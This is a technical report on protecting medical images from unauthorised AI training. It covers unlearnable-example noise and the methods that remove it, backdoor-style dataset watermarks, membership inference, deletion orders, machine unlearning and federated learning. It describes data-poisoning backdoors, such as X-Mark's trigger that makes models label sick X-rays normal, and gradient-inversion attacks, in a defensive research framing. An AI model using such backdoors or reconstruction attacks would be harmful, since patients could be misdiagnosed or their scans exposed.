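Many medical images are mostly empty. A slide of cells has a blank background, and a CT slice shows black air around the body. In *Medical Unlearnable Examples* (2024), Sun, Liu and colleagues argue that ordinary methods waste much of their noise on these areas, where it does little and where anyone who crops the picture removes it. Their method, Sparsity-Aware Local Masking (SALM), alters only the pixels that matter most to the model:

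1. The software takes a batch of images with their current noise and calculates the gradient for every pixel, which is how much the loss would change if that pixel became slightly brighter.
2. It ranks the pixels by gradient and keeps the top 10%.
3. It moves those pixels a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, without exceeding the limit of 8/255.
4. It trains its own model briefly on the altered images and starts again with the next batch.

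The update to the noise *z* is

$$z \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}_{\rho}\big(z-\alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}(M\odot g)\big)$$

where *g* is the gradient, *M* is 1 for the chosen pixels and 0 for the rest, α is the size of the step, and "clip" cuts any excess back to the limit. An image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 pixels, so each step changes about 78 of them. The ranking can change from round to round, so the finished noise may cover more than a tenth of the image.

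Sun and colleagues tested SALM on MedMNIST, a collection of medical image sets shrunk to 28 by 28 pixels. They trained ResNet-18 on each set with and without the noise, then tested it on unaltered images. The table's last column, which is not from their paper, shows the score a program would get by always giving the most common answer in the test set.

| Dataset | Content | Accuracy without noise | Accuracy with SALM | Always the commonest answer |
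|---|---|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST | Bowel tissue, 9 types | 90.7% | 11.8% | 18.6% |
| ChestMNIST | Chest X-rays, 14 findings | 94.7% | 27.6% | about 95% |
| DermaMNIST | Skin lesions, 7 types | 73.5% | 8.7% | 66.9% |
| OCTMNIST | Retinal scans, 4 types | 74.3% | 21.2% | 25.0% |
| PneumoniaMNIST | Children's chest X-rays, 2 types | 85.4% | 63.9% | 62.5% |
| BreastMNIST | Breast ultrasound, 2 types | 86.3% | 53.2% | 73.1% |
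| OrganAMNIST | CT slices, 11 organs | 93.5% | 69.0% | 18.5% |

The drop in accuracy is a poor guide to how well the noise worked. Accuracy on PneumoniaMNIST fell by only 21.5 percentage points, one of the smallest drops, but the model was hardly better than a program that answers "pneumonia" every time, so the protection was nearly complete. On OrganAMNIST the drop was slightly larger, yet the model still named the right organ in more than two-thirds of cases. Organs differ a lot in shape and position, which may be why the model learned them despite the noise.

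ChestMNIST has the second-largest drop in the table and is the hardest to interpret. Its score is the average accuracy over 14 yes-or-no questions, one for each finding, and the correct answer is "no" about 95% of the time. The model trained on unaltered X-rays scored no better than always answering "no" would. The model trained on protected X-rays must have reported many findings that were not there. Accuracy does not show whether that model could still rank sick patients above healthy ones, but AUC would have.

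Several models trained on protected scans scored much lower than they would have by always giving the most common answer. This would be expected if they relied on the added noise and, without it, gave nearly all ordinary scans the same wrong label. Any developer who tries such a model on ordinary scans will notice the poor results.

Of the methods the researchers compared, SALM gave the lowest accuracy on 8 of the 12 small datasets. All three older methods lowered accuracy further than SALM on BreastMNIST, and one of them brought it down to 7.3% on TissueMNIST, a set of kidney-cell images, compared with 21.4% for SALM.

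### Other networks, filters and cropping

A hospital cannot know which network a company will use. Sun and colleagues made the noise with ResNet-18 and then trained three other networks on four of the datasets. When a tenth of the pixels were altered, the accuracy of all four networks stayed between 8.7% and 27.3%. This is good evidence that the noise transfers between networks of a similar kind. But all four networks are fairly old designs, published between 2014 and 2017, and the researchers did not test the large pretrained models that many developers now start from.

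Developers often smooth medical images before training to remove graininess, which might also remove the protective noise. The researchers tried three common filters, each of which replaces a pixel with a type of average of the 3-by-3 block around it. Accuracy stayed below 30% in 11 of the 12 tests. The exception was DermaMNIST with a Gaussian filter, which gives more weight to the central pixel. Accuracy in that test rose to 40.6%, compared with 74.7% for unprotected images. All three older methods resisted that filter better, one of them only slightly.

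Cropping did not help the developer either. On PathMNIST, it reduced accuracy from 14.9% to 5.3% with the protected images and from 90.9% to 82.5% with the unprotected ones.

SALM has the same weakness when only part of a dataset is protected. With noise on 80% of the PathMNIST images, accuracy was 88.3%, about the same as for a model trained only on the unaltered 20%. Sun and colleagues see this as a way for each hospital in a joint dataset to protect its own contribution. That is a fair reading, but a hospital could not rely on it to prevent a commercial product altogether.

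### Does the noise affect diagnosis?

Sun and colleagues conclude that the altered images do not impede diagnosis, but they did not ask any doctors to read them. They relied on scores of how similar the altered images are to the originals. On one of these, SSIM, SALM scored 94.4 out of 100, about the same as two of the older methods, while the third scored 99.9.

A high similarity score does not show that a diagnosis is safe, because two scans can be almost identical and still differ in a small but crucial detail. SALM also adds its noise to the areas that are most informative for the model, which may often be where a radiologist looks. These experiments could not have settled the question, because an image of 28 by 28 pixels is too small for a radiologist to diagnose from.

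The limit of 8/255 comes from research on everyday photographs, and some scans have much fainter contrasts. Radiologists often view an abdominal CT with the grey scale spread over 400 Hounsfield units, which measure tissue density. A change of 8/255 is then about 13 units, and some liver tumours differ from the surrounding tissue by little more than that. The noise varies from pixel to pixel, so it would not usually hide such a tumour, but it could make a faint edge harder to see or change a measurement of texture.

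To test this properly, radiologists would have to read original and altered full-size scans without knowing which was which. Until someone runs that test, hospitals should keep the originals for care and add the noise only to copies they release. The risk then falls on people who use the copies, such as students and researchers.

### How authorised users are meant to train

In the diagram that introduces SALM, authorised users get results comparable to those from the original data, but Sun and colleagues describe no way of achieving this and report no experiment on it. The simplest solution would be to give authorised users the original scans, or the noise so that they can subtract it. Either way, the hospital would again have to rely on a contract and secure storage, and the noise would protect only the public copy.

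*Ungeneralizable Examples* (Ye and Wang, 2024) proposes a more ambitious solution. The owner chooses one network in advance, including its starting values, and designs noise that lets this network learn almost as it would from the original images. The noise is also designed to mislead other networks and make the authorised network's knowledge hard to copy. On CIFAR-10, the authorised network reached 93.9% accuracy, compared with 95.1% on the original images, while four other networks reached only 26% to 36%. When those networks also learned from the authorised network's answers, they reached 32% to 48%.

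The method seems too rigid for hospitals, because research groups want to try many designs. Protection weakened even with two authorised networks, and the unauthorised ones reached 43% and 49%. A developer who obtained the authorised network's starting numbers could presumably train it too, so the owner would have to keep them secret. Ye and Wang did not test the method on medical images.

### Ways to undo the noise

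Researchers have found several ways to train on unlearnable examples. Huang and colleagues tested one themselves, adversarial training. In this method, the developer adds the most harmful small noise to every training image so that the model learns only features that survive it. This brought accuracy on CIFAR-10 back to 79%.

Jiang, Diao and colleagues (2023) went further in *Unlearnable Examples Give a False Sense of Security*. They cleaned the images with a diffusion model, a type of model that learns to remove noise, which they trained on 10,000 unprotected, unlabelled photographs. It added enough random noise to each protected photograph to drown out the protective pattern, then removed both together while keeping the result close to the protected photograph. Any model could then train on the cleaned images in the normal way.

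The table shows the accuracy of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in their tests. Without protection, the score was 95.3%. The last column is for a later version of the noise, which other researchers had designed to withstand adversarial training.

| What the developer does | Original noise | Hardened noise |
|---|---|---|
| Trains normally | 21.2% | 20.5% |
| Uses adversarial training | 84.8% | 49.2% |
| Uses the best of three simple conversions | 93.0% | 92.8% |
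| Cleans the images with a diffusion model | 93.1% | 92.2% |

The most damaging results came from simple conversions. Turning the photographs grey restored 93.0%, and saving them as JPEG files, a format that discards fine detail, restored 81.5%. Turning images grey would probably not work on X-rays or CT scans, which are already grey, but it might work on skin photographs and tissue slides. JPEG conversion could undo the protection by accident, because researchers routinely convert scans to JPEG, as the Japanese team did before sending its PET scans to OpenAI's models.

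Diffusion cleaning needs unprotected images similar to the protected ones, which are easy to find for common types of scan. MIMIC-CXR and ChestX-ray14 alone contain almost 490,000 chest X-rays, and hospitals cannot add noise to copies that people have already downloaded. The images may not need to be very similar. When Jiang and colleagues trained the cleaning model on photographs of house numbers, it still brought accuracy on CIFAR-10 back to 89.3%.

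In *Unlearnable Examples Give a False Sense of Data Privacy* (2023), Dang, Hu and colleagues describe an attack that needs no extra images. They noticed that the model learns real features as well as the noise during the first few passes through the protected data, and only later depends on the noise. After every pass, their software checks whether the classes have become suspiciously easy to separate inside the model. If so, it restores the version saved one pass earlier and slows learning in the model's first layers, where the problem starts.

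This staged training raised average accuracy across six networks on CIFAR-10 from 21.5% to 63.4%. Adding random colour changes and a final round of training brought it to 88.5%. The full method took 3.6 hours instead of 0.7, a delay that would matter little to a company. It was less reliable on larger photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, where training on unprotected images gives about 80% accuracy. There it raised one network's accuracy from 6.6% to 68.2%, but another's only from 14.8% to 40.5%.

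Neither team tested medical images, and Sun and colleagues did not test SALM against adversarial training, JPEG compression or diffusion cleaning. SALM might resist these attacks better than the original noise does, and a diffusion model that has never seen a rare tumour could blur it away along with the protection. But SALM uses the same basic mechanism, with the noise confined to fewer pixels, so the attacks would probably still work to some extent.

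### How the defenders have replied

Defenders keep designing noise that resists the latest attack. The hardened noise in the table withstood adversarial training, but other researchers later found that simple conversions defeated it. *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) surveys 48 methods for preventing unauthorised training on images. It lists only three as resistant to the kind of cleaning that Jiang and colleagues used, and two of those aim to stop image generators, not diagnostic models.

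Hospitals are at a permanent disadvantage because they can't change the noise in scans they have already shared, while a developer can keep the files until a better way to defeat the noise appears.

A mathematical proof could break this cycle if it covered every attack. Zhang and colleagues list one method of this kind, provably unlearnable examples (PUE, 2025), which studies how much a developer could still learn by adjusting or recovering a model's parameters. They class it as "white-box", meaning that it relies on access to the model the developer will use, which a hospital rarely has. They found no evidence that the method is ready for use.

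Zhang and colleagues suggest judging these methods by how much extra data, computing and effort a developer needs to get a usable model. By that standard, the noise may still be worthwhile against someone who downloads a dataset and trains on it without much thought. It would do little against a company with engineers and a reason to want those particular scans.

### Outlining organs and lesions

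Many medical models perform segmentation, marking which pixels belong to an organ or a lesion, for example to plan radiotherapy. The usual score is the area that the model's outline shares with an expert's, divided by the total area that the two outlines cover.

Liu, Ye and colleagues (2023) tested error-minimising noise on this task in *Securing Biomedical Images from Unauthorized Training with Anti-Learning Perturbation*. They used Kvasir-SEG, a set of pictures from inside the bowel on which doctors have outlined polyps (small growths). A model trained on the original pictures scored 79.8%, and one trained on the altered pictures scored 0.0%. Adversarial training, which had largely cancelled the noise's effect on photographs, raised the score only to 4.5%.

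This is the most impressive result on medical images, though it comes from a single dataset. Segmentation may be easier to sabotage because every pixel has its own label, so the noise can follow the expert's outline exactly, and the model may learn to trace the noise instead of the polyp. Liu and colleagues did not try cleaning the images with a diffusion model.

Zhang and colleagues also describe UMed (2024), a method for medical segmentation that builds its misleading signal around the outlines and textures that matter for the task. According to their survey, its tests did not include countermeasures, so it is unclear whether it would work against them.

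### Full-size scans and large pretrained models

Most of these experiments used very small images. Sun and colleagues repeated theirs on 224-by-224-pixel versions of the datasets. Accuracy fell from 92.7% to 25.4% on the chest X-rays and from 84.1% to 57.4% on the pneumonia set, but only from 95.2% to 82.1% on OrganAMNIST.

Even these images are much smaller than hospital scans. A chest X-ray can measure about 2,500 by 3,000 pixels, and developers usually shrink it before training. Reducing it to 224 by 224 merges roughly 150 original pixels into each new one, which is a far stronger filter than the 3-by-3 filters in the tests. Fine noise added to the full-size file would mostly average out. A hospital could make the noise coarser so it survives shrinking, but doctors might then be more likely to see it.

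In the test closest to a real hospital archive, Liu and colleagues added error-minimising noise to the chest X-rays in CheXpert. The accuracy of models trained on the images fell only from 82.0% to 76.7%, and doubling the noise limit lowered it to 70.5%. The researchers wrote that their protection did not work well on this task. SALM protected the small ChestMNIST images much better than error-minimising noise did, but Sun and colleagues did not test it on CheXpert.

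Pretrained models are probably a bigger problem. Many developers start with a model trained on millions of other images and train it further on a smaller set of scans. Such a model can already recognise edges, shapes and perhaps anatomy, so it has less need to rely on the noise. In their survey, Zhang and colleagues write that this weakens the usual kinds of unlearnable example, and that a 2026 method called BAIT is meant to counter it. They do not mention any test of BAIT on medical images.

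An early experiment on faces suggested the same. Huang and colleagues altered the photographs of 50 people in a collection of more than 10,000. The trained model named those people correctly only 16% of the time, compared with 86% for everyone else. But it could still judge well whether two photographs showed the same protected person, because it had learned from everyone else's photographs how to tell faces apart. A model trained on many hospitals' scans could likewise learn enough anatomy from unprotected scans to interpret a protected one.

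The noise in Huang's method and in SALM also depends on the labels that the owner used. If a developer downloads X-rays protected for pneumonia and trains a model to measure the heart or to generate new X-rays, the noise may no longer match the answers. Zhang and colleagues list newer methods that do not assume particular labels, or that target models trained on pairs of images and text, but a hospital would have to guess which kind of training to prevent.

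### Whether hospitals use it

Hospitals do not appear to be using unlearnable examples. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 48 methods, only two of which were made for medical images, and they do not report any hospital using either. They also describe evidence from outside controlled benchmarks as scarce across the field.

Hospitals have good reasons to hesitate besides the weak protection. Most public collections of scans exist so that researchers can train models on them, which the noise would prevent. In *A Survey on Unlearnable Data*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out that making the noise for a large archive takes a lot of computing. They also warn that the technique could be used anti-competitively, for example by a company that releases spoiled data to slow down its rivals.

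The noise could also harm patients. A student might download a dataset without knowing it is protected, train a model on one part and test it on the rest. The test images contain the same kind of noise, so the model would probably seem excellent and then fail on real patients. A hospital could prevent this by stating that it has altered the images, but dishonest developers would then also know to remove the noise. A watermark leaves the model working normally, so a hospital that uses one does not face this choice.

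Unlearnable examples make more sense for medical pictures that people need to see but nobody needs to train on, such as photographs on a clinic's website, teaching slides and figures in journals. The owner loses little by altering them, and the main threat is casual scraping. Even for these pictures, the noise has to suit the scraper's training method.

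## Proving that a model was trained on a hospital's images

Adding faint noise to scans rarely stops a determined developer from training on them, so a hospital also needs a way to detect unauthorised use and prove it to a court or regulator. This is difficult because often only the developer knows which data a model was trained on.

### Where suspicion comes from

Published documents are the easiest place to look for evidence. I-MED announced its joint venture in a press release, and the paper on Annalise.ai's X-ray tool gave the number of training images and where they came from.

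Disclosure laws now help a little. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, as Zhang and colleagues note in their survey. Developers use an official template to list the names of large public datasets and the most heavily scraped websites, so a hospital might learn that a chatbot's developer had used a collection containing its X-rays. California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their datasets, including the sources or owners and whether the data include personal information.

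Neither law would normally cover a program that only detects collapsed lungs. Even a developer that complies may describe its data too broadly for a hospital to recognise its own scans. These summaries can give a hospital reason to question a developer, but they will seldom prove that the developer used the hospital's scans.

### How a dataset watermark works

A dataset watermark is a hidden pattern that leaves a testable trace in models trained on the data. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Black-box Dataset Ownership Verification via Backdoor Watermarking*, designed one for owners who can only send images to the suspect model and read its answers. Suppose a hospital wants to publish skin photographs with ten possible diagnoses:

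1. The hospital chooses a faint pattern and one diagnosis, such as "harmless mole". It adds the pattern to a small share of the photographs that already have this diagnosis, so every label stays correct.
2. A developer trains a model on the photographs, and the model learns to connect the pattern with "harmless mole".
3. The hospital adds the pattern to new photographs of other conditions and submits them to the model.
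4. It counts the "harmless mole" answers and compares the total with chance.

If an innocent model has a one in ten chance of giving the marked answer each time, the probability of at least 8 such answers in 10 queries is

$$P(X\ge 8)=\sum_{k=8}^{10}\binom{10}{k}(0.1)^k(0.9)^{10-k}\approx 3.7\times 10^{-7}$$

or about 1 in 2.7 million. The result depends heavily on how many answers the model can give.

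| Marked answers in 10 queries | Chance with ten possible answers | Chance with two possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| At least 2 | 26% | 99% |
| At least 4 | 1.3% | 83% |
| At least 6 | 0.015% | 38% |
| At least 8 | 0.00004% | 5.5% |

Many medical models answer only yes or no. *EMA* (2021), which tested a different kind of audit on chest X-rays, suggests that auditors get less information from a model with only two classes. Auditors can make up for this with more queries. With two equally likely answers, the probability of getting at least 80 matches in 100 queries by chance is less than one in a billion.

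The calculation assumes that a model that was not trained on the hospital's images has a one in ten chance of matching on each query. A model that labels every odd-looking photograph a harmless mole would match 10 times out of 10, even if it had never trained on the hospital's images.

Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024), in *Data Taggants*, avoid this problem by making test images out of random pixels and giving each one a random label. They then subtly alter some training images so that a model trained on them tends to give the test images those labels. A model that wasn't trained on the altered images can match the random labels only by chance, however it usually classifies images.

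The researchers tested this method on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs in 1,000 classes, and altered 0.1% of the images. A match meant that the chosen label was among the model's ten most likely answers, which happens by chance 1% of the time. When the suspect model had the same design as the owner's, it matched on 87.5% of the test images, with no measurable loss of accuracy. When it used a different family of network and different image processing, it matched on only 7.5% to 12.5%, which is weak evidence with only ten test images.

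Even this guarantee holds only on average over all the random choices the owner might have made. In *Are AI Watermarks Valid?*, Dao, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a promised false-alarm rate of 1% for watermarks in AI-generated text and images can hold on average but fail for the one secret key in use, including on chest X-rays. They recommend a stricter threshold, 0.0025% for a promised rate of 1%. Eight matches out of ten would still meet the stricter threshold.

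### Tests on medical images

Kulkarni, Guo and Huang (2026), in *X-Mark*, tested a watermark on the chest X-rays in CheXpert. Shrinking an X-ray can destroy a fine pattern, so they trained a network to draw a coarser mark, different for each X-ray, mainly in the chest area. They marked only X-rays labelled "no finding", at a rate of 10%.

A model trained on the marked dataset classified every marked X-ray of a sick patient as normal. Marking 1% of the images was enough to produce the same effect. On unmarked X-rays the model was 84.9% accurate, compared with 81.9% for a model trained only on unmarked images. The marks probably didn't improve diagnosis, since variants of the method scored from 80.2% to 84.9%, but they didn't measurably reduce accuracy.

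The test checks whether the mark raises the model's probability of "no finding" by more than 25 percentage points. The average rise was 84 points in the model trained on marked images and 26 points in the innocent model, so the mark raises this probability even without training on marked images. The test did not flag the innocent model (p = 0.41), but a rough calculation from the published figures suggests it would have with a margin of 20 points. Bouaziz and colleagues criticise earlier watermark tests for choosing such margins without justification. *Dataset Ownership Verification in Contrastive Pre-trained Models* (2025) reports that a watermark test on general image models caught the real misuse but also flagged innocent models.

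X-Mark also leaves a hidden fault in every model trained on the data, including models trained by authorised researchers. Anyone who obtained the marking program could make these models classify a sick patient's X-ray as normal. A hospital that used such a watermark should at least have it trigger a less dangerous answer than "no finding".

*HoneyImage* (Zhu, Han and Yang, 2025) describes a method that selects images models tend to get wrong and alters them slightly, but keeps the correct labels. The owner then checks whether the suspect model does much better on these images than a model the owner has trained without them. In tests on 10,015 skin photographs and about 25,000 abdominal CT slices, using 1% of each collection for the check, the paper reports strong detection with little effect on accuracy. But the owner has to decide what counts as "much better", and a company could dispute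 that.

### Why membership inference is not proof

A hospital that never marked its scans could try membership inference, which looks for the extra confidence a model shows on images it was trained on. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* that this method can't provide convincing evidence against a commercial model.

One objection to testing a model for a hospital's images is that the hospital cannot measure how often the test would wrongly implicate an innocent developer. To do so, it would have to train the same model repeatedly without its scans, keeping everything else unchanged. But the hospital does not know the rest of the training data or the exact method, and could not afford to retrain a large model anyway. Knolle and colleagues could train 200 models per dataset because they controlled the data themselves.

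The hospital could instead run the test on scans taken after the developer finished the model, but these may come from a newer scanner or different patients, which could also explain the model's lower confidence. Scans from just before and just after the model's cut-off date are more alike, but the developer may have stopped collecting medical images much earlier, in which case neither set was used in training.

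Another substitute is to compare published items with versions that the owner kept back. Zhang, Das and colleagues object that publishing an item also changes the rest of the training data. A model that had never trained on the Harry Potter books would still favour the name "Harry Potter" over an unused alternative, because so many websites mention it. This objection is weaker for X-rays, since few people write about any particular X-ray.

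A court might accept weaker evidence than a statistician would, because in a civil case the hospital may only need enough to obtain the developer's training records, which could then settle the question. But a weak test is easy to attack. *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) found that tests for whether an image was used in training often flag images that merely resemble the training images, and describes how an accused company could use this to discredit the evidence before a judge. This could be a serious problem for hospitals, because normal chest X-rays from different places look so alike.

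### Evidence that avoids the problem

The owner can avoid having to train a comparison model by making a random choice before releasing the data. Suppose a hospital draws one of 1,000 faint patterns by lot and adds it to its images. Later it measures how strongly the suspect model responds to each of the 1,000 patterns and ranks them. If the developer never used the images, the draw had no influence on the model, so the real pattern is equally likely to come anywhere in the ranking. The chance of a false alarm is then

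$$\text{false-alarm rate}\le \frac{k}{N}$$

where *N* is the number of patterns and *k* is the lowest rank that the hospital will accept as evidence. If it accepts only the top 10 of 1,000, the rate is at most 1%, however strangely the model behaves.

A hospital could apply the same logic without altering any images, by choosing at random which patients' scans to hold back. If the model was clearly more confident about the released scans than the withheld ones, the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance. Holding back scans would make the public dataset smaller.

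Zhang, Das and colleagues also accept watermarks based on a secret random key. The random labels in *Data Taggants* meet this condition, but X-Mark's fixed answer does not. The researchers also accept near-exact reproduction of training data, because a model could have produced so many other outputs instead. This evidence would work against an image generator that copies patients' scans, but not against a diagnostic model that returns only a few numbers.

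### Limits in practice

A hospital first needs access to the suspect model. Developers often sell medical software only to other hospitals, so the hospital may need a customer's help, and the supplier's terms may forbid such tests. The software may also reject test images made of random pixels. *Radioactive data* (Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues, 2020) describes an early method that detected training on marked images when only 1% of the training images were marked, and a result that strong would arise by chance less than once in 10,000 times. But the method works best with access to the model's parameters, which companies rarely publish. A contract giving the hospital audit rights would be more useful here than any watermark.

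Further training can weaken the trace. *SoK* (2024), a review of dataset auditing, tested several methods against further training on clean data and other countermeasures. Detection fell by at most 11.3% for three of them, but by up to 40.9% for another. X-Mark survived further training, but its researchers adjusted only the model's last layers, and a company could retrain every layer. The mark also became less effective when they shrank the X-rays to 64 by 64 pixels.

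Companies usually combine data from many sources, which may dilute a mark, and Bouaziz and colleagues did not test this. Zhang and colleagues found that researchers had tested dataset tracing only on benchmarks, and warned that people can remove or forge the evidence.

A dishonest owner could forge evidence by searching for a pattern that a model happens to react to and claiming to have planted it. Before releasing its images, a hospital should therefore give a neutral party a record of the random choices it used to plant its own pattern. Zhang and colleagues say it is still unsettled who may run a test for a planted pattern, which secrets the owner must reveal and how the accused can contest the result.

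A mark does not show whether the developer had permission to use the images. A hospital could use it to trace who passed them on only if it had given each recipient a differently marked copy.

### Orders to delete a model

If a hospital can show misuse, the strongest remedy is to have the model deleted. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against unfair and deceptive business practices, has obtained several such deletion orders.

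In 2021 the FTC settled with Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app. The agency alleged that the company had misled users about face recognition and kept the photos of people who had deactivated their accounts. Everalbum had to delete those photos and the face-recognition models it had developed with users' pictures. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to pay $1.5 million and to destroy algorithms built on data that its Kurbo app had collected from children without their parents' permission.

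The FTC took similar action in 2023 against the doorbell camera maker Ring and the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. Rite Aid also had to tell other companies to delete the images they had received and any algorithms built on them. A hospital would want an order like this if its scans had spread to other companies.

None of these orders concerned hospital images, and there seems to be no public example of one that did. The FTC could act against an AI company that lied about where its scans came from, but it has little authority over non-profit hospitals, and breaking a research licence is not automatically a deceptive practice. All four cases ended in settlements, so they do not show how far a court would let the FTC go if a company contested the case.

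A hospital can complain to the FTC but cannot demand an order. Because the FTC can compel a company to hand over its records, the hospital's evidence only has to be strong enough to prompt an investigation. In Europe, the European Data Protection Board said in December 2024 that national regulators could order the deletion of a model if its developer had processed personal data unlawfully.

### Removing scans from a finished model

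Deleting a useful diagnostic tool may seem excessive if one hospital supplied only a small part of its training data. Machine unlearning is a cheaper alternative, in which the developer adjusts the finished model to behave as if it had never trained on certain images. The standard for comparison is a model fully retrained without those images.

In *Does Machine Unlearning Preserve Clinical Safety?*, Falcao and Cordeiro tested three common ways to make a model forget some of its training images. The simplest continues training on the other images, so that the model gradually forgets the unwanted ones. Another gives the unwanted images wrong labels and trains the model on them again. The third does the same but changes only the parts of the model that matter most for those images.

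The experiment used 10,015 photographs of skin lesions, classed as malignant or benign, and removed 20% of the training images. The retrained model found 77% of the malignant lesions in the test set, but the three unlearned models found only 68% to 72%. Among 100 patients with malignant lesions, that would mean 5 to 9 more missed diagnoses. Average accuracy across the two classes hardly changed, because the unlearned models were better at recognising benign lesions, so a developer who checked only that figure would not have noticed the extra missed diagnoses.

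Wrong labels probably explain part of this. With only two classes, the wrong label for a malignant lesion is always "benign", so relabelling trains the model to miss cancer. When Falcao and Cordeiro changed the third method to make the model uncertain about the removed malignant images instead, the model found 78% of malignant lesions. But after the simplest method, which uses no wrong labels, the model still found only 71%, so wrong labels can't be the whole cause.

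The finding depends mostly on this one experiment. When the researchers removed half of the skin images, or used bowel-tissue slides instead, the standard methods found a share of malignant cases within two percentage points of the retrained model's.

The three unlearning methods also did not match retraining well in the skin experiment. On a measure based on membership inference, the retrained model scored 21.3 and the unlearned models scored between 5.5 and 10.8. A hospital outside the company could hardly run this comparison, because it would need the retrained model that unlearning is meant to make unnecessary. It should therefore ask the developer for evidence that the removal worked, and for the rate of missed disease before and after unlearning.

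## Taking the model to the images: federated learning and the European Health Data Space

Removing scans from a finished model is difficult and may make it miss more disease, so hospitals have good reason to keep the scans out of developers' hands. In federated learning, each hospital's images stay on its own computers, and the model is sent there for training. From 2029, the European Union's health data law will require developers who use scans to work inside a controlled computer system that they cannot copy patients' images out of. Either arrangement would prevent stray copies like those that ended up on Kaggle and Hugging Face. But the developer still wants to take the trained model away, and patients may still object to its purpose.

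### How federated learning works

A coordinator, which may be a university, a company or one of the hospitals, chooses a starting model and repeats four steps:

1. It sends every hospital a copy of the current model.
2. Each hospital trains its copy for a short time on its own labelled scans.
3. Each hospital returns the changed numbers, called an update, and reports how many scans it used.
4. The coordinator averages the updates, and the result becomes the model for the next round.

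Training can take hundreds of rounds. In the usual averaging rule, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, larger hospitals count for more:

$$w_{new}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{n_k}{n}\,w_k$$

Here *w*ₖ represents the model's weights after training at hospital *k*, *n*ₖ the number of scans at that hospital, and *n* the total number of scans across all *K* hospitals.

Suppose three hospitals train a model together, and one of its numbers starts the round at 0.50.

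| Hospital | Scans | Share of all scans | Number after local training | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University hospital | 6,000 | 60% | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| County hospital | 3,000 | 30% | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| Island hospital | 1,000 | 10% | 0.90 | 0.09 |

The new value is 0.36 + 0.12 + 0.09 = 0.57. A plain average would give 0.63, because it would give the island's 1,000 scans the same weight as the university's 6,000.

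Training on the island's scans gave a much higher value, but the shared model moved only slightly towards it. This is useful if the difference comes from a faulty scanner, but if the island has older patients, the shared model may work poorly for them. The island hospital can train the finished model a little further on its own scans, though it then needs staff who can do this and test the result.

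### What hospitals have gained from it

*Federated learning for predicting clinical outcomes in patients with COVID-19* (Dayan, Roth and colleagues, 2021) reports one of the largest tests of the method. Twenty institutions around the world trained a model that combined chest X-rays with vital signs and laboratory values to predict how much oxygen a patient would need. Its average AUC across the sites was 16% higher than that of models trained at a single site. On other sites' patients, the advantage was 38%.

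These figures measure what a hospital gains over working alone, which matters most to small hospitals. The institutions never pooled their scans in one place, so the figures do not measure how much accuracy federated learning loses compared with pooling.

In a later and even larger study, *Federated learning enables big data for rare cancer boundary detection*, Pati, Baid and colleagues (2022) trained a model on brain scans from 6,314 patients with glioblastoma, a rare brain cancer, at 71 sites. Few hospitals could collect that many cases alone. The model was 33% better than one trained on public scans at outlining the part of the tumour that surgeons aim to remove.

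Routine use is much less common than research. A 2024 review by Teo and colleagues found 612 studies of federated learning in health care, only 5.2% of which involved a real-life application. Some networks have since moved further. Six German university hospitals used their radiology network, RACOON, to train a model that outlines diseased areas of the lung, and it performed better than those made by combining the hospitals' models in simpler ways. In the United States, the Cancer AI Alliance, which four cancer centres formed in 2024, launched a federated platform in 2025. The EU also funds Cancer Image Europe, which links collections of cancer scans and lets some hospitals keep their scans on their own systems.

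The remaining work is mostly practical. Every hospital needs suitable computers and staff to run the training, and all must label their scans the same way. The coordinator cannot look at the images, so it may not notice that one hospital has mixed up two diagnoses. Hospitals also have to run outside software next to their patients' records, and their security teams will rightly want to inspect that software.

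### How an update can reveal a scan

In federated learning, the scans stay at the hospital, but the model updates are computed from them. RSNA reports in its article on the privacy risks of imaging AI that attackers can use these updates to infer or reconstruct training data.

The reason is easiest to see in a very simple model that multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds up the results and then adds one more number, the bias. If the hospital trains it on a single scan, the adjustment to each weight equals the brightness of its pixel times an error term, and the adjustment to the bias equals the error term alone. The coordinator can therefore recover the whole scan by dividing the adjustment to each weight by the adjustment to the bias. For example, if these are 0.28 and 0.002, the pixel's brightness was 140.

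Real updates are much harder to reverse, because a hospital normally trains on many scans per update and their effects blend together. Hatamizadeh, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *Do Gradient Inversion Attacks Make Federated Learning Unsafe?*, found the published attacks impractical in real federated training, then designed one that worked under more realistic conditions. The risk is probably small for a hospital that trains on thousands of scans per round and larger for a clinic that trains on a few dozen.

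Secure aggregation reduces this risk by hiding each hospital's update from the coordinator. Every pair of hospitals agrees on a secret random number, called a mask. One hospital adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it, so the masks cancel when the coordinator adds up the updates. The table applies this to the earlier example, where each hospital sends its weighted change from the starting value of 0.50.

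| Hospital | Weighted change | Masks | What the coordinator receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| University hospital | +0.06 | +5.20 − 3.10 | 2.16 |
| County hospital | −0.03 | −5.20 + 1.70 | −3.53 |
| Island hospital | +0.04 | +3.10 − 1.70 | 1.44 |
| Total | +0.07 | 0 | 0.07 |

The coordinator learns that the value should rise by 0.07, to 0.57, but not what change each hospital proposed. In a real system, the masks are so large and varied that each message looks random.

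Secure aggregation has limits. If the university and county hospitals pool their own figures, they can subtract them from the total and work out the island hospital's. It also prevents the coordinator from spotting a faulty or malicious update. Even with secure aggregation, the finished model may have memorised some patients' scans. Differential privacy limits this but makes the model somewhat less accurate.

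### Who controls the finished model

In federated learning, the scans stay at each hospital while the model travels between the hospitals and a coordinator. After the last round of training, the coordinator has a complete copy of the model, and usually so does every hospital. If the coordinator is a company, it may sell the model or adapt it for another purpose unless a contract forbids this. A hospital that withdraws halfway through stops contributing, but its earlier contributions remain in the model.

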